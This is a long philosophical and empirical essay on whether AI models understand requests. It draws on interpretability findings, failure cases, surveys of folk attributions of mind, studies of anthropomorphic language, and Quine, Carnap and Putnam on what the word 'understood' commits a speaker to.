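The researchers gave the network many of these sums with their answers, but no rule. It soon got all of them right but did badly on sums the researchers had held back. It had apparently memorised a table, like LOOK-UP. They kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes its score on the held-back sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. This happened only when the training penalised large weights, which favours a compact general method over a large table of stored answers.

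By examining the weights and switching off parts of the network, the researchers worked out the method. The network treats each number *n* as a turn through an angle of 2π*n*/113, and represents the turn by its sine and cosine. If *A* and *B* are the angles for the two numbers, it combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

The network uses a matching formula for the sine. A turn of more than a full circle wraps around to the right place, so the network never has to subtract 113. For each possible answer, it then turns back by that amount and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. For 55 + 71, turning back by 13 leaves no angle, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

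But 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. So the network does the same calculation on five circles at once, some of which turn faster. On a circle that turns twenty times as fast, 14 scores only 0.44. Fast circles also give some wrong answers high scores. If a circle turns twice as fast, 70 scores 0.998, but on the original circle it scores almost −1. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and only the right answer scores high on every one.

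The researchers also tested this circuit separately at different points in training and found that the network built it gradually while still relying on memorised answers. The score on new sums rose sharply later, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished network meets the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for understanding why something is so. It relies on true geometrical facts, brings many sums under one principle, and can handle sums it has never seen. I hesitate to go that far, because a pocket calculator also adds by a general method and few people think it understands addition. But the network is a counterexample to the idea that a system trained on nothing but prediction can only memorise or count. Without being given the equation, it went from working like LOOK-UP to working more like EQUATION.

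Large models are messier. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate processes that work out the last digit to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of good general methods, memorised answers and crude shortcuts. In a 2025 experiment they cite, Merullo and colleagues removed one group of components from a model. The model largely stopped reciting memorised text and became worse at answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

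This mixture makes it hard to say whether a model understood something on a particular occasion, because a correct answer may have come from the general method, a shortcut, or both. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have forms of understanding, but that these don't justify the trust we would place in a person who relied on a few general principles.

### What failures show

People who deny that models understand often point to simple questions that a model gets wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the inference roughly as follows:

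1. If a model has a certain ability, it should do well on any kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this kind.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

The last step is sound only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the knowledge or ability someone has, from *performance*, what they do with it. A tired speaker can know English grammar perfectly and still make mistakes. The adding network likewise contained a general method for a while but still failed the sums that the method could solve.

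Older models often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a problem with perception. It is weak evidence about whether the model could count.

Another old failure looks worse. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 people found that models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. But people make similar mistakes. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "Two" without noticing that it should have been Noah, and we don't conclude that they can't understand questions. So a system can make such mistakes and still understand,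 though this doesn't show that the model understood the riddle.

Researchers can sometimes find both the mechanism behind a competence and the cause of its failure in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz describe work from 2025 on arguments such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions." The conclusion is absurd, but it follows if there are some apples. The researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly whatever the subject, but other mechanisms that react to the content can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept the argument.

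Evidence from models' failures can also go out of date. In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models typically struggled to discover a new rule on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a family of tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have since scored far higher on that version, so the 2025 scores are no longer a reason to think that language models can't find new rules.

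A model's successes need to be interpreted as carefully as its failures. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may have seen the test questions in training, or may rely on a superficial feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Researchers can write new questions, but it is unclear how different from the old ones they have to be. If we take a familiar story about a character with a false belief and change only the names, a model that has memorised the original may still pass. Millière and Buckner also think models continue to fail on deceptively simple puzzles, although their example, about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers, dates from 2023.

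The argument from failure works much better for a single request than for models in general. If the assistant does nothing when the user writes "Can Dana and I talk once I've eaten?", it probably didn't understand that message. But a fluent speaker of Portuguese can also fail to understand a particular sentence. To show that the assistant can't understand requests, a critic would need failures that are common, persist in current models, and have no better explanation.

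### "It only predicts the next word"

The other popular argument for denial doesn't depend on how well a model does. It goes like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. This explains everything that the model writes.
3. So we have no reason to suppose that it understands anything.

Millière and Buckner call one version of this the *redescription fallacy*. People who commit it overlook later training, which rewards a model for things other than predicting text, such as being helpful. They also confuse the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what it does. For example, natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more offspring, but people do many things besides reproduce.

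According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the argument needs two further premises. One is that the explanations compete, so accepting "It predicted the next token" means giving up "It understood the request". We don't usually think this way about people. We can explain which neurons moved the secretary's hand and still say that he moved the meeting because he understood what the user wanted. Prediction doesn't exclude reasoning either. Predicting the next word well after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic.

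The other premise is that the explanation from training is better. It is simpler, since it doesn't mention understanding, but simplicity should decide only between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and the adding network shows how little this one explains. The researchers trained the network towards the same goal while it was memorising answers and later while it was building a general method. Knowing the goal wouldn't tell us which of the two it was using, and so whether it could solve a new sum.

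A sceptic can argue that the model matches superficial patterns, which is a better rival to understanding as an explanation. It predicts that the model will fail when we change the pattern but keep the problem the same. To support this explanation, the sceptic has to test the model or look inside it, and can't rely on how developers trained it.

Grzankowski and colleagues allow one important exception. We would expect a model trained on many descriptions of feelings to be able to write that it feels anxious whether or not it felt anything, so training plausibly does compete with experience as an explanation for such a report. This doesn't show that the model has no experiences, but it removes the usual reason for believing the report.

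### Does understanding need experience?

Some people require experience for all understanding. The definition in *Do Zombies Understand?* states this requirement explicitly, and Strawson's view implies it if understanding is a mental property. Others require experience only for certain subjects. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't yet had the experiences that go with the word, not that she doesn't know the word.

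Some philosophers also think that understanding depends on being able to imagine things consciously. A person may know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, and then understand that fact much better, or in a new way, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Perhaps a system without conscious experience could learn the number and miss what the comparison adds.

Even in these cases, experience might be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have to experience love to build a good internal model of it, but that the model itself is the understanding. If so, a system that acquired an equally good model in some other way would also understand love, though it is unclear whether there is another way.

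Lyre thinks experience has little to do with whether words are meaningful to a system. He cites evidence that people can process a word's meaning without being aware of the word, and that this affects how they respond to the next one. But these people are conscious, and responding faster to a related word is much less than understanding a request. The evidence counts against the claim that every step in understanding is conscious, but it is compatible with the view that only a conscious being can understand.

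Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that today's models probably don't have experiences. Some of these researchers think consciousness depends on the detailed workings of a living body. Others think a machine could be conscious in principle, but that current language models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that sustain an internal state, or a "global workspace" that makes information from separate parts of the system available to all of them. David Chalmers has suggested that developers could add the missing features within about a decade.

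These are reasons for doubt, not test results. The theories disagree, and as Chen and colleagues point out, researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience. Better behaviour wouldn't settle the matter without a theory that links behaviour to experience.

Asking the assistant is no better. When Lyre asked ChatGPT in November 2023, it replied, "I lack true comprehension or awareness." He suspected that OpenAI had trained it to avoid suggesting it was conscious. Such training would make a model deny having experiences whether or not it had any, and merely imitating human writing might lead a model to claim experiences it lacked.

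### Which requirements do models meet?

If understanding a request only requires working out what someone wants and acting on it, today's assistants can do that for a great many requests, and anyone can test them on new ones. If it requires some contact with the world, they have that too, provided that text, images and tools count. If it requires a body that moves around among the things it talks about, an ordinary chat assistant doesn't qualify, however well it scores on language tests.

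The evidence on internal structure is more mixed. Researchers have found concepts, representations of a changing situation and general methods inside neural networks, so these networks contain more than word statistics. However, the clearest findings come from small networks and older models. Someone would still have to investigate whether a current assistant used a general method or a shortcut to answer a particular request.

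Whether today's models meet the requirements about history and intention depends more on philosophy than on further tests. We know roughly how developers train models, but people who agree about the training can disagree about whether it connects a model's internal states to Dana in the right way. They can also disagree about whether a system that represents what Dana needs to know, and writes a note accordingly, *intends* to tell her.

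No current test can show whether a model has conscious experience. Most specialists doubt that current models do, so a user who thinks understanding requires experience has some reason to think that "It understood me" is false. She would have the same reason whether the assistant moved the right meeting or the wrong one.

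## What do speakers mean and hearers infer?

Many of the arguments so far depend on what ordinary users mean by "It understood me". Mallory thinks many users are pretending, while Grzankowski and colleagues treat what people say about language models as evidence about what mental words cover. Neither claim rests on a survey. Psychologists have asked thousands of people about the minds of chatbots and robots, but mostly about consciousness, intelligence or intentions, so we have to check how far each result applies to "understand".

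### Ratings of ChatGPT

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, and 67% chose a number above 1. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* announced the result as "Most people say yes", and Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* described it similarly.

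The headlines overstate the finding, because the 67% includes anyone who chose 2. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* surveyed 1,736 people in Poland and found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on a scale with the same range. The same caution applies to that figure.

In a follow-up, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults the question about consciousness in the summer of 2024. This time 43% chose the lowest rating, and the median was 6. The same people also rated ChatGPT for twenty other mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning and planning, averaged 59 out of 100, and the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12.

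Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found a similar gap with a longer list of capacities. In November 2024 they asked 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to rate language models on forty capacities, using a seven-point scale. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.6, emotional ones 1.75, and bodily ones such as feeling tired 1.1. When they asked a new group about ten of these capacities in August 2025, the cognitive ratings were slightly lower, although the models had improved since.

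So people who use mental words for chatbots don't generally think of them as having feelings. If people use "understand" as they use "know", most users who say "It understood me" probably don't mean that the assistant had an experience. But "understand" wasn't among the twenty states in the follow-up. The list of forty apparently included "understanding how others are feeling", but that is about understanding people, not requests.

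A rating of 59 for "knowing" is also hard to interpret. One person may give it because they think ChatGPT knows about 59% of what it seems to know. Another may be 59% sure that it knows anything, and a third may feel that "knows" is a slightly generous word for what it does.

### What researchers say

The best-known poll that did use the word "understand" is from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language-technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51% agreed. About two-thirds agreed when the question was about models that also learn from other data, such as images, so some evidently thought that learning from more than text mattered.

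Each researcher had to decide what "in some non-trivial sense" meant. Two who agreed completely about what such a model could do might have given opposite answers, because only one of them counted a reliable ability as a non-trivial kind of understanding.

Other polls of experts mostly concern consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3% of professional philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100.

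These numbers don't establish whether most experts think understanding requires consciousness. Half of one group accepted the first claim and hardly anyone accepted the second, but the 2022 question was about what a model *could* do. Someone who expects conscious machines by 2100 might have agreed with it and still held that nothing understands without experience. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both understanding and consciousness.

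### "Jimmy saw green"

On the shorthand reading, people say "understood" because it is the most convenient word. Experimental philosophers have tested a similar idea, but with the word "saw" and a much simpler machine.

In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a robot called Jimmy, with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms, which picked out a box of the right colour and moved it. Most of the people they asked agreed that Jimmy saw red, but denied that a robot like Jimmy felt pain. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people had chosen "saw" only because the question gave them no other way to say that the robot had registered the colour. In *You, Robot* (2014), they offered alternatives. According to Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, participants could select any of these statements that seemed right to them:

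- Jimmy detected green.
- Jimmy saw green.
- Jimmy located the green box.
- Jimmy identified the green box.
- Jimmy moved the red box. (This one was false, to catch people who hadn't read carefully.)

Only 7 of 25 people (28%) selected "Jimmy saw green" to describe the robot. Other participants read the same story about Timmy, an ordinary student, and 16 of 28 (57%) said that he saw green. This looks like good evidence for the shorthand reading, since many people seem to drop the mental word for the robot when a plainer one is available.

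But 57% is strangely low for a student who has just sorted boxes by colour, and only half the participants said that he had detected green. Sytsma concluded that something about the list was discouraging people from choosing these answers. "Saw green" sounds a little odd next to "located the green box", and people who think "detected" and "saw" mean the same thing here may select only the first. He ran four studies of his own, changing the list a little further each time.

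In the first, which had 90 participants and changed only the colour in the original wording, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. When Sytsma changed the statement to "Jimmy saw the blue box", slightly more than half of the people who read about Jimmy selected it. When he also moved "detected" further down the list, the proportion rose again. Finally, he removed "detected", and a clear majority chose "saw", although they could still have said only that Jimmy had located or identified the box.

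The last study is the least useful here because it removes "detected", the alternative that Fiala, Arico and Nichols most wanted people to have. The third is better because it kept "detected" as an option, and most people still chose "saw". Sytsma also mentions that participants in the original experiment explained their answers. If they had said "saw" for lack of a better word, many of them should have mentioned it, but they didn't.

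So people don't seem to say that a robot "saw" something merely because they lack another word. They may still use "saw" loosely, since a person can select both "identified" and "saw" without believing that "saw" adds anything.

No published experiment seems to do the same for "understood" and a chatbot, and the result could well be different. People may be stricter about "understand" than about "see" or even "know". In four experiments from 2016, Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo found that someone needs a deeper explanation for people to say that she *understands* why something happens than for them to say that she *knows* why. People who made this distinction most strongly also tended to be more selective about whom they would defer to as an expert.

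These experiments were about people and explanations. A secretary needs no deep explanation to understand a request to move a meeting, so the experiments matter more for a sentence such as "The model understands diagnosis". A hearer may take that sentence to mean that the model is an expert worth deferring to, which is more than a high rating for "knowing" would suggest.

### Mental verbs in print

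Studies of existing texts avoid the artificial questions of a survey, because the writers didn't know their words would be studied. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduces an automatic measure of how far a text treats something as human. The program hides the word for the thing and uses a language model to compare how likely "she" or "he" is in the gap with how likely "it" is. In "The assistant understood the request", for example, it would hide "The assistant". The score is higher when the rest of the sentence more strongly suggests a person.

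Scores on the measure rose steadily across fifteen years of research papers and were highest in papers about language models. Headlines of news stories about the research scored higher than the papers the stories cited.

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language in the Reporting*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues had people label human-like descriptions of AI in a year of abstracts from the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and in news articles from the same period. They found at least some in 74% of the abstracts and 88% of the articles.

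Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. News from the States reports that they studied news writing from around the world and were surprised to find that it didn't typically describe AI in human terms. Even when journalists used a verb such as "learns", the context often showed that they weren't treating the program like a person.

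The two results are compatible, because an article needs only one human-like phrase to count towards the 88%. But the methods also differ. Mackiewicz and Aune read each verb in context and asked whether it humanised the machine, so they had to decide how the writer meant it. That is the question we want to use the evidence to answer, and a reader who thinks "learns" can be literally true of machines would sort the sentences differently from one who thinks it is always a metaphor.

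AnthroScore doesn't require such decisions, but it doesn't measure what the writer means. A joke can get a high score and a solemn claim that "it is conscious" a low one. The scores also depend on how people ordinarily use the verb. If enough people write that chatbots understand things, "understood" will gradually become a weaker sign that the subject is human, and a language model trained on their writing will give such sentences lower scores. Researchers could then observe the word's meaning widening, as that of "fly" did, but scores from different decades would be difficult to compare.

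### What the wording does to hearers

A hearer may not take "understood" the way the speaker means it. The most direct test of mental wording found surprisingly little effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented sixteen products and briefly described each in both human-like and mechanical terms. The 954 participants saw pairs of products of the same kind, such as two personal assistants, with one picked at random to have the human-like description and the other the mechanical one. They chose which product they would personally trust more, or which would give its users better results.

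When asked about their own trust, participants chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, no better than chance. Inie and colleagues also separated four kinds of human-like wording. One presented the system as a thinker that might "know", "believe" or "decide", and 57% preferred it in the first of their two studies. But the products described this way were all recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second study, the researchers used the thinking verbs for AI tutors and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared. The recommendation systems and personal assistants, now described with verbs such as "collect" and "choose", kept an advantage of about the same size.

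So the verbs about thinking don't seem to be especially good at creating trust. People may just like warmer descriptions for certain products, presumably including calendar assistants. However, everyone in these studies was comparing two different products that they would never use, and many gave reasons unrelated to the wording, such as that a truck carrying goods is safer to automate than one carrying people.

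Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues changed much more than a few verbs. Before collecting the ratings described above, they showed most participants one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video gave models higher ratings for mental capacities, 2.76 on average against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing further conclusions. But they didn't trust the models more, and they reported less trust in what models write than viewers of the tool video did.

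In the second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video went along with the self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

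How much people trust a chatbot seems to depend on which mental states they attribute to it. Participants in the study by Colombatto and colleagues also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing one that supposedly came from ChatGPT. These supposed ChatGPT answers actually came from earlier participants, and only 62% were right. People who rated ChatGPT higher for intelligence took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher for experience took it slightly less often. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a hearer who is told "It understands" will rely on a chatbot more if she takes the remark to be about competence, but not if she takes it to be about feelings.

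Other wording can also affect how people judge AI systems. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn showed that people found the same chatbot more or less trustworthy and empathetic depending on what they had been told about it. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which calling an AI system an agent or an instrument affected how people divided the blame for harm between the system and its makers. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* mentions research in which people expected more competence from "artificial intelligence" than from "decision support systems" or "machine learning".

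None of these experiments varied the word "understands" on its own, so we don't know what it adds to a description that is otherwise the same.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose 70% of users in a survey agree with "The assistant understood my request". We would know that they are willing to use the sentence, but not which of the five readings they have in mind. A user who thinks the assistant consciously grasped her request will agree, and so will one who means only that the meeting is in the right place on the calendar. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a user may reject the sentence either because the assistant did badly or because he thinks that nothing without a body understands anything, however well it performs.

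People also seem willing to use mental words without believing that they describe real mental states. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of many studies, which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, therefore distinguishes between saying that a robot has a mental state and believing that the state is real. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, give the example of Donald Duck. We say that he thinks the chipmunks want to steal his pancakes, but we don't suppose that he really has this thought.

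They then asked 66 Swedish speakers directly whether robots have thoughts and intentions. For today's robots, 47 chose the statement that robots "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", 16 said they didn't know, and only 3 chose the statement that robots have them. For robots in principle, including future ones, the numbers were 34, 20 and 12. The participants next considered a series of claims about the mind, such as "Thinking is a biological process", and could then change their answer about robots in principle. All but six kept it.

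This small pilot study comes closer than any ordinary survey to testing whether people mean what they say. The result suggests that most people would not stand by a literal claim about a robot's thoughts. However, the word "genuine" appears only in the negative statement. Someone who thinks that robots have thoughts in some modest sense could easily choose that statement, meaning only that those thoughts aren't the genuine human kind. The study also didn't examine how the participants normally talk. To show that someone uses "The robot wants to get past" loosely, we need to hear him say it and then ask him about it.

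Thellman and colleagues distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. We can't choose our beliefs, but we can accept a claim for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. A user could likewise accept "It understood me" while working with the assistant and not believe it when she thinks it over later. Thellman and colleagues think the steady answers are a sign of belief, though they admit that the questions in between were brief and rather general.

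### An experiment that could separate the readings

A better experiment would show people the log of what the assistant did with the request about Dana and first ask them to describe it in their own words. Some would say "understood" without prompting, and we want to know what those people mean by it. A separate group would read the same log with a human secretary doing the work, to show how people answer when nobody doubts that the word is literal.

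The researchers would then offer alternatives, such as "It processed the request correctly" and "It worked out what the user wanted". Given the trouble with Jimmy, they should give all the statements the same form and put them in random order. It would also help to ask people which one statement they would keep. Someone who chooses "processed the request correctly" over "understood", and feels that nothing is missing, was probably using "understood" as shorthand.

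Next they would present each person with a claim that should matter on some readings of "understands" but not on others, and ask whether she wants to take the word back. They might tell one group that the assistant had only copied from an old template that happened to fit, and ask another to suppose that scientists had established that the assistant has no experiences.

| What she meant by "It understood me" | She learns about the template | She supposes that it has no experiences | Someone objects, "It didn't really understand" |
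|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding literal, requiring experience | Withdraws it | Withdraws it | Disagrees |
| Undemanding literal | Withdraws it | Keeps it | Disagrees |
| Metaphorical | May keep it, if the likeness still seems good | Keeps it | Agrees, and says that it was a comparison |
| Make-believe | May say that the helper was only copying | Keeps it | Agrees, once she steps out of the pretence |
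| Shorthand for a correct result | Keeps it | Keeps it | Agrees, and describes the calendar instead |

For people who think understanding requires contact with the world, the supposition would have to be about that instead.

Some people will take the word back simply because a researcher seems to expect it. The secretary case checks for this, since anyone who also takes the word back when it describes him is giving way to pressure. The researchers could also include a plain metaphor, such as the thirsty lawn, to see how people respond when they have no literal claim to defend.

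What hearers infer needs a separate test. Half would read "The assistant understood the request", and the other half "The assistant made the right calendar change and sent a suitable note". Both groups would then say whether they expect the assistant to cope with a second Dana, whether it knew why she needed a reason, whether it cared about her, and whether they would let it arrange the whole of next week. Any difference between the groups would come from the word "understood". *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar setup, a system that can explain the same behaviour of a simulated robot in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms.

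Speakers and hearers may give different answers. If most speakers meant "understood" as shorthand, but hearers who read it were much more confident about the second Dana, then the word would regularly convey more than speakers meant by it.

The hardest person to classify in this experiment would be one who uses "understood" as shorthand for a robust ability, and not just for a correct result. She would withdraw the word when she heard about the template, as would someone with the undemanding reading, so the researchers could tell the two apart only by offering a description of the ability in place of the word. Many users have probably never thought about whether they would accept that replacement, so the researchers might be helping them form an opinion instead of measuring one they already had.

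## Can the word be used without taking a stand on minds?

A user with no opinion about machine minds may still want to say that the assistant understood her, but whether that is true may depend on things she has no opinion about. In 1700, "There is water in this glass" was true only if the glass contained H₂O, although nobody had heard of hydrogen. A statement's *metaphysical commitment* is what has to exist or be the case for it to be true, and speakers can take on such commitments without noticing.

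### Is there such a thing as an understanding?

In his 1948 essay *On What There Is*, the philosopher W. V. Quine suggested a way to find out which things a statement commits us to. We restate it in the form "There is something that ..." and ask what must exist for the restatement to be true. "Dana has a brother" becomes "There is someone who is Dana's brother", so a brother must exist. "Dana is tall" requires Dana, but not a further thing called tallness. Similarly, "The assistant understood the request" requires an assistant and a request, but not a further thing called an understanding. If the user says that the log contains two misunderstandings, she seems to be counting misunderstandings as things, but she can instead say that the assistant twice took a request the wrong way.

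Saying when or where a model understood something may commit a speaker to an event or state of understanding, but that commitment does not by itself imply a mind. Donald Davidson argued in 1967 that "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom" is about an event, a buttering, and says that it took place in the bathroom. This explains why it follows that Jones buttered the toast. If "It understood me at 9:15" works similarly, it commits the speaker to an event or state of understanding. "The jam set at midnight" also commits the speaker to an event, without implying that jam has a mind.

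By Quine's criterion, then, a user who says the assistant "understood" is not committed to a mysterious object inside the machine. But "understood" still has to be true of the assistant, and the criterion doesn't settle the main dispute, which is about what that requires.

### A decision or a discovery?

Rudolf Carnap thought that some questions that seem to be about what exists are really about how to talk. In a 1950 essay, he distinguished questions we ask within a way of speaking from questions about whether to adopt it. Anyone who has learned to talk about numbers can ask whether there is a prime between 90 and 100, and work out that 97 is one. A philosopher who already knows this might still ask whether there are *really* numbers. Carnap thought this question had no true or false answer, and made sense only as a practical question about whether talk of numbers is worth having.

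On this approach, people who already say that assistants understand things can ask whether this one understood which Dana the user meant, and they can use the log to help answer. Whether to talk about assistants this way would be a practical choice. Quine objected that there is no sharp line between changing one's language and changing one's mind, and "understand" is a good example of his point. The word brings habits people formed with each other, such as relying on someone who has understood, rather than a fresh set of rules. Whether those habits suit an assistant is partly a question of fact.

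Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reached a conclusion about consciousness like Carnap's. He imagined a robot, Oscar, with the same psychology as a human being, in the sense that its internal states relate to each other, to what it senses and to what it does just as ours do. Putnam looked for an argument that would settle whether Oscar is conscious, and rejected every one he considered.

The philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots can't be conscious. If a flower in your garden turned out to be full of gears and tiny furnaces, he reasoned, you would call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that structure decides whether something is alive, so Putnam's robot Oscar isn't alive and, since only living things can be conscious, isn't conscious either. Putnam answered that structure matters so much for plants because plants don't do much. For something that acts like a person,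 he thought, the way its behaviour is organised should count for more.

Putnam's own argument adds a second generation of machines. Suppose that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, and a robot philosopher wonders whether the new robots have experiences, though it already knows everything about their physical and psychological make-up. Putnam saw no reason to think that there is a further property that the new robots either have or lack and that the philosopher can't detect. He thought we are in the same position with Oscar, so the question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until we decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, he thought, "Oscar is conscious" is like "The present King of France is bald", a sentence we understand but that is neither true nor false.

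Putnam would have decided in the robots' favour. He thought discriminating against them for having hard body parts was as silly as discriminating against people for their skin colour. The philosopher Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, found him "too ready to give robots the vote".

The argument only partly applies to "understands." Putnam stipulated that Oscar's psychology matches ours, whereas nobody knows how far an assistant's does. As with Dijkstra's submarines, we could settle by decision only what remains open once we know the facts about the machine. Someone who decides to count assistants as members of her linguistic community has still taken a stand, even if no fact forced her to.

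### What comes with the word

Some distinctions from the philosophy of language help show what using the word commits a speaker to. A sentence *entails* a claim if the sentence can't be true when the claim is false. It *presupposes* a claim if people who use it take the claim for granted, even when they deny the sentence or turn it into a question. It merely *suggests* a claim if a speaker can deny the claim afterward without contradicting herself. "He moved the meeting" entails that the meeting is at a different time. It presupposes that there was a meeting, since someone who says "He didn't move the meeting" or asks "Did he move the meeting?" also takes that for granted. It may suggest that he had permission, but "He moved the meeting, and he had no business doing so" is consistent.

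The same tests work on "The assistant understood my request".

| Possible commitment | A sentence to try | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There was a request | "It didn't understand my request." | Presupposed: the denial takes it for granted too |
| It was right about what she wanted | "It understood my request but was wrong about what I wanted." | Entailed: the sentence is contradictory |
| It had some relevant ability | "It understood my request, but nothing it could do or say would have been any different if it hadn't." | Probably entailed: it is hard to make sense of the sentence |
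| It has inner states like a person's | "It understood my request, but it works quite differently from a person." | At most suggested |
| It had an experience | "It understood my request, but it has no experiences." | Disputed |
| It has moral standing | "It understood my request, and switching it off would wrong nobody." | At most suggested |

The table's treatment of inner states matches Putnam's view that using an everyday psychological word correctly doesn't presuppose a state that we could pick out in some other way, or that is the same in everyone. People said their neighbours understood things long before they knew anything about brains. As we saw with Block's table of stored replies, the user may still need the assistant to have *some* suitable internal structure, even if she couldn't describe it.

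"It didn't understand me" usually gives the impression that the assistant is the kind of thing that can understand. But the speaker can cancel that impression, as in "It didn't understand me, because it's a parking meter."

The row about experience is difficult because the test relies on our sense of what is contradictory, and people who disagree about understanding will disagree about that. Strawson would presumably hear a contradiction where many users hear none. Even if no one heard one, understanding without experience might still be impossible. "There is water in the glass but no hydrogen" would not have sounded contradictory in 1700 to somebody who had just learned what "hydrogen" meant, yet it couldn't have been true. So the test can show that experience isn't part of what most people mean by "understood", but to show that understanding without experience is possible, the user needs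 a theory, such as the one on which Grzankowski and colleagues treat knowledge as undemanding and consciousness as demanding.

### Asking only when the word is appropriate

Following Wittgenstein, Shanahan prefers to ask how people use a word, or should use it, and dislikes claims about what something *is* in some deeper sense. He had once written that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it does is predict sequences, and readers took him to mean that chatbots are *just* predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. In his 2024 clarification, he says he did not mean this and wishes he had been more careful. He explains that when he writes that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" of a model, even where it would be appropriate of a person who said the same thing. He did not intend words such as "really"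 and "literally" to make a metaphysical claim.

To judge whether a use is appropriate, he asks how far it is from the word's original setting. For "belief", that setting is one where somebody wonders whether a pot across the room is full of water. Another person walks over, looks in and reports back, and what they both do next depends on what that person found. A program that only keeps a conversation going can't check the pot, however well it talks, so he thinks "belief" needs fewer caveats as engineers add vision, tools and a body.

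The ordinary setting for "understand" seems slightly different. Someone says "Bring me the pot", and the other person brings it, asks which pot, or brings the wrong one and goes back when told "No, the other one." The calendar assistant is quite close to this case because it can look things up, act and take correction. But a plain conversational program is sometimes just as close. If the user pastes in a paragraph and asks for a shorter version, the conversation already contains everything the request is about, and a camera would add nothing. So which systems come closest to the ordinary case of understanding depends on the request.

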